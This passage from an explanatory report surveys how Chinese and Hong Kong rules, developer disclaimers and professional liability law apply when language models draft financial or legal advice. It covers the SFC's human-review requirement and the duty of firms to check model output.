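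General conduct rules also apply, whoever or whatever drafts the advice. Since February 2026, suitability rules have required banks and insurers to match products to clients. In April 2026 the central bank and seven other bodies issued measures on marketing financial products online, and these took effect on 30 September (law firm Han Kun, 2026). A bank that publishes advertising copy on its app must comply with them whether a model or its staff wrote the copy.

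Hong Kong's circular deals most directly with the risks of language models. It took effect on 12 November 2024 and treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses, because a hallucination could lead someone to buy an unsuitable product. For these uses, a firm must validate the model, keep monitoring it, and test whether small changes to a prompt change the answer. A person must also check the output for factual accuracy before the client receives it.

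The circular covers models that a firm builds, buys or downloads as open source, so a Hong Kong broker that adopted XuanYuan3 could not rely on Du Xiaoman's tests alone. The human check also rules out the cheapest kind of service, in which a chatbot gives personal investment advice that nobody reads first. The circular binds a mainland bank's subsidiary if it has an SFC licence, but not the bank itself.

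### What developers' disclaimers change

Developers of open models generally try to leave the checking to users. LaWGPT's developers, for example, ban its use for real legal work, so a firm that used it for clients would break that ban even if the output were correct.

Models built on Llama 2 or Llama 3 also carry Meta's conditions. Meta supplies both "as is" and makes users responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. Its acceptable use policy forbids the unauthorised or unlicensed practice of law, finance and other professions. A licensed lawyer can still use a model for research under this policy, but a website can't use one to sell legal advice without qualified staff.

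In disputes over open-source AI software, Chinese courts may also find that a developer is not liable if it supplied code modules free of charge and publicly explained their functions and safety risks, according to *以人为本智能向善* (2026). The Supreme People's Court placed this rule among its articles on intellectual property. It is uncertain whether the rule would protect someone who released the weights of a legal model that then gave bad advice.

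Under Article 506 of the Civil Code, a disclaimer in a contract cannot exclude liability for personal injury, or for property loss caused intentionally or through gross negligence. A company that sold a legal model knowing that its statute database was years out of date could not safely rely on a disclaimer.

A developer's disclaimer also does not protect a professional from claims by her own client. Suppose the dismissed worker had hired a lawyer, whose assistant took the three-year deadline from a specialised model. Under Article 54 of the Lawyers Law (2017 version), the law firm must compensate a client for losses caused by its lawyer's fault, and can recover the money from the lawyer if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The firm could try to recover the money from the model's supplier instead, but the supplier would point to its warnings and to the firm's failure to look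 up the deadline.

Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) argue in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* that users generally have a duty to review a model's output, and that professional users whose work creates high risks should also manage those risks, control the quality of the data they enter and keep the system up to date. For a law firm, that would mean replacing repealed articles in the statute library before a lawyer sees a draft.
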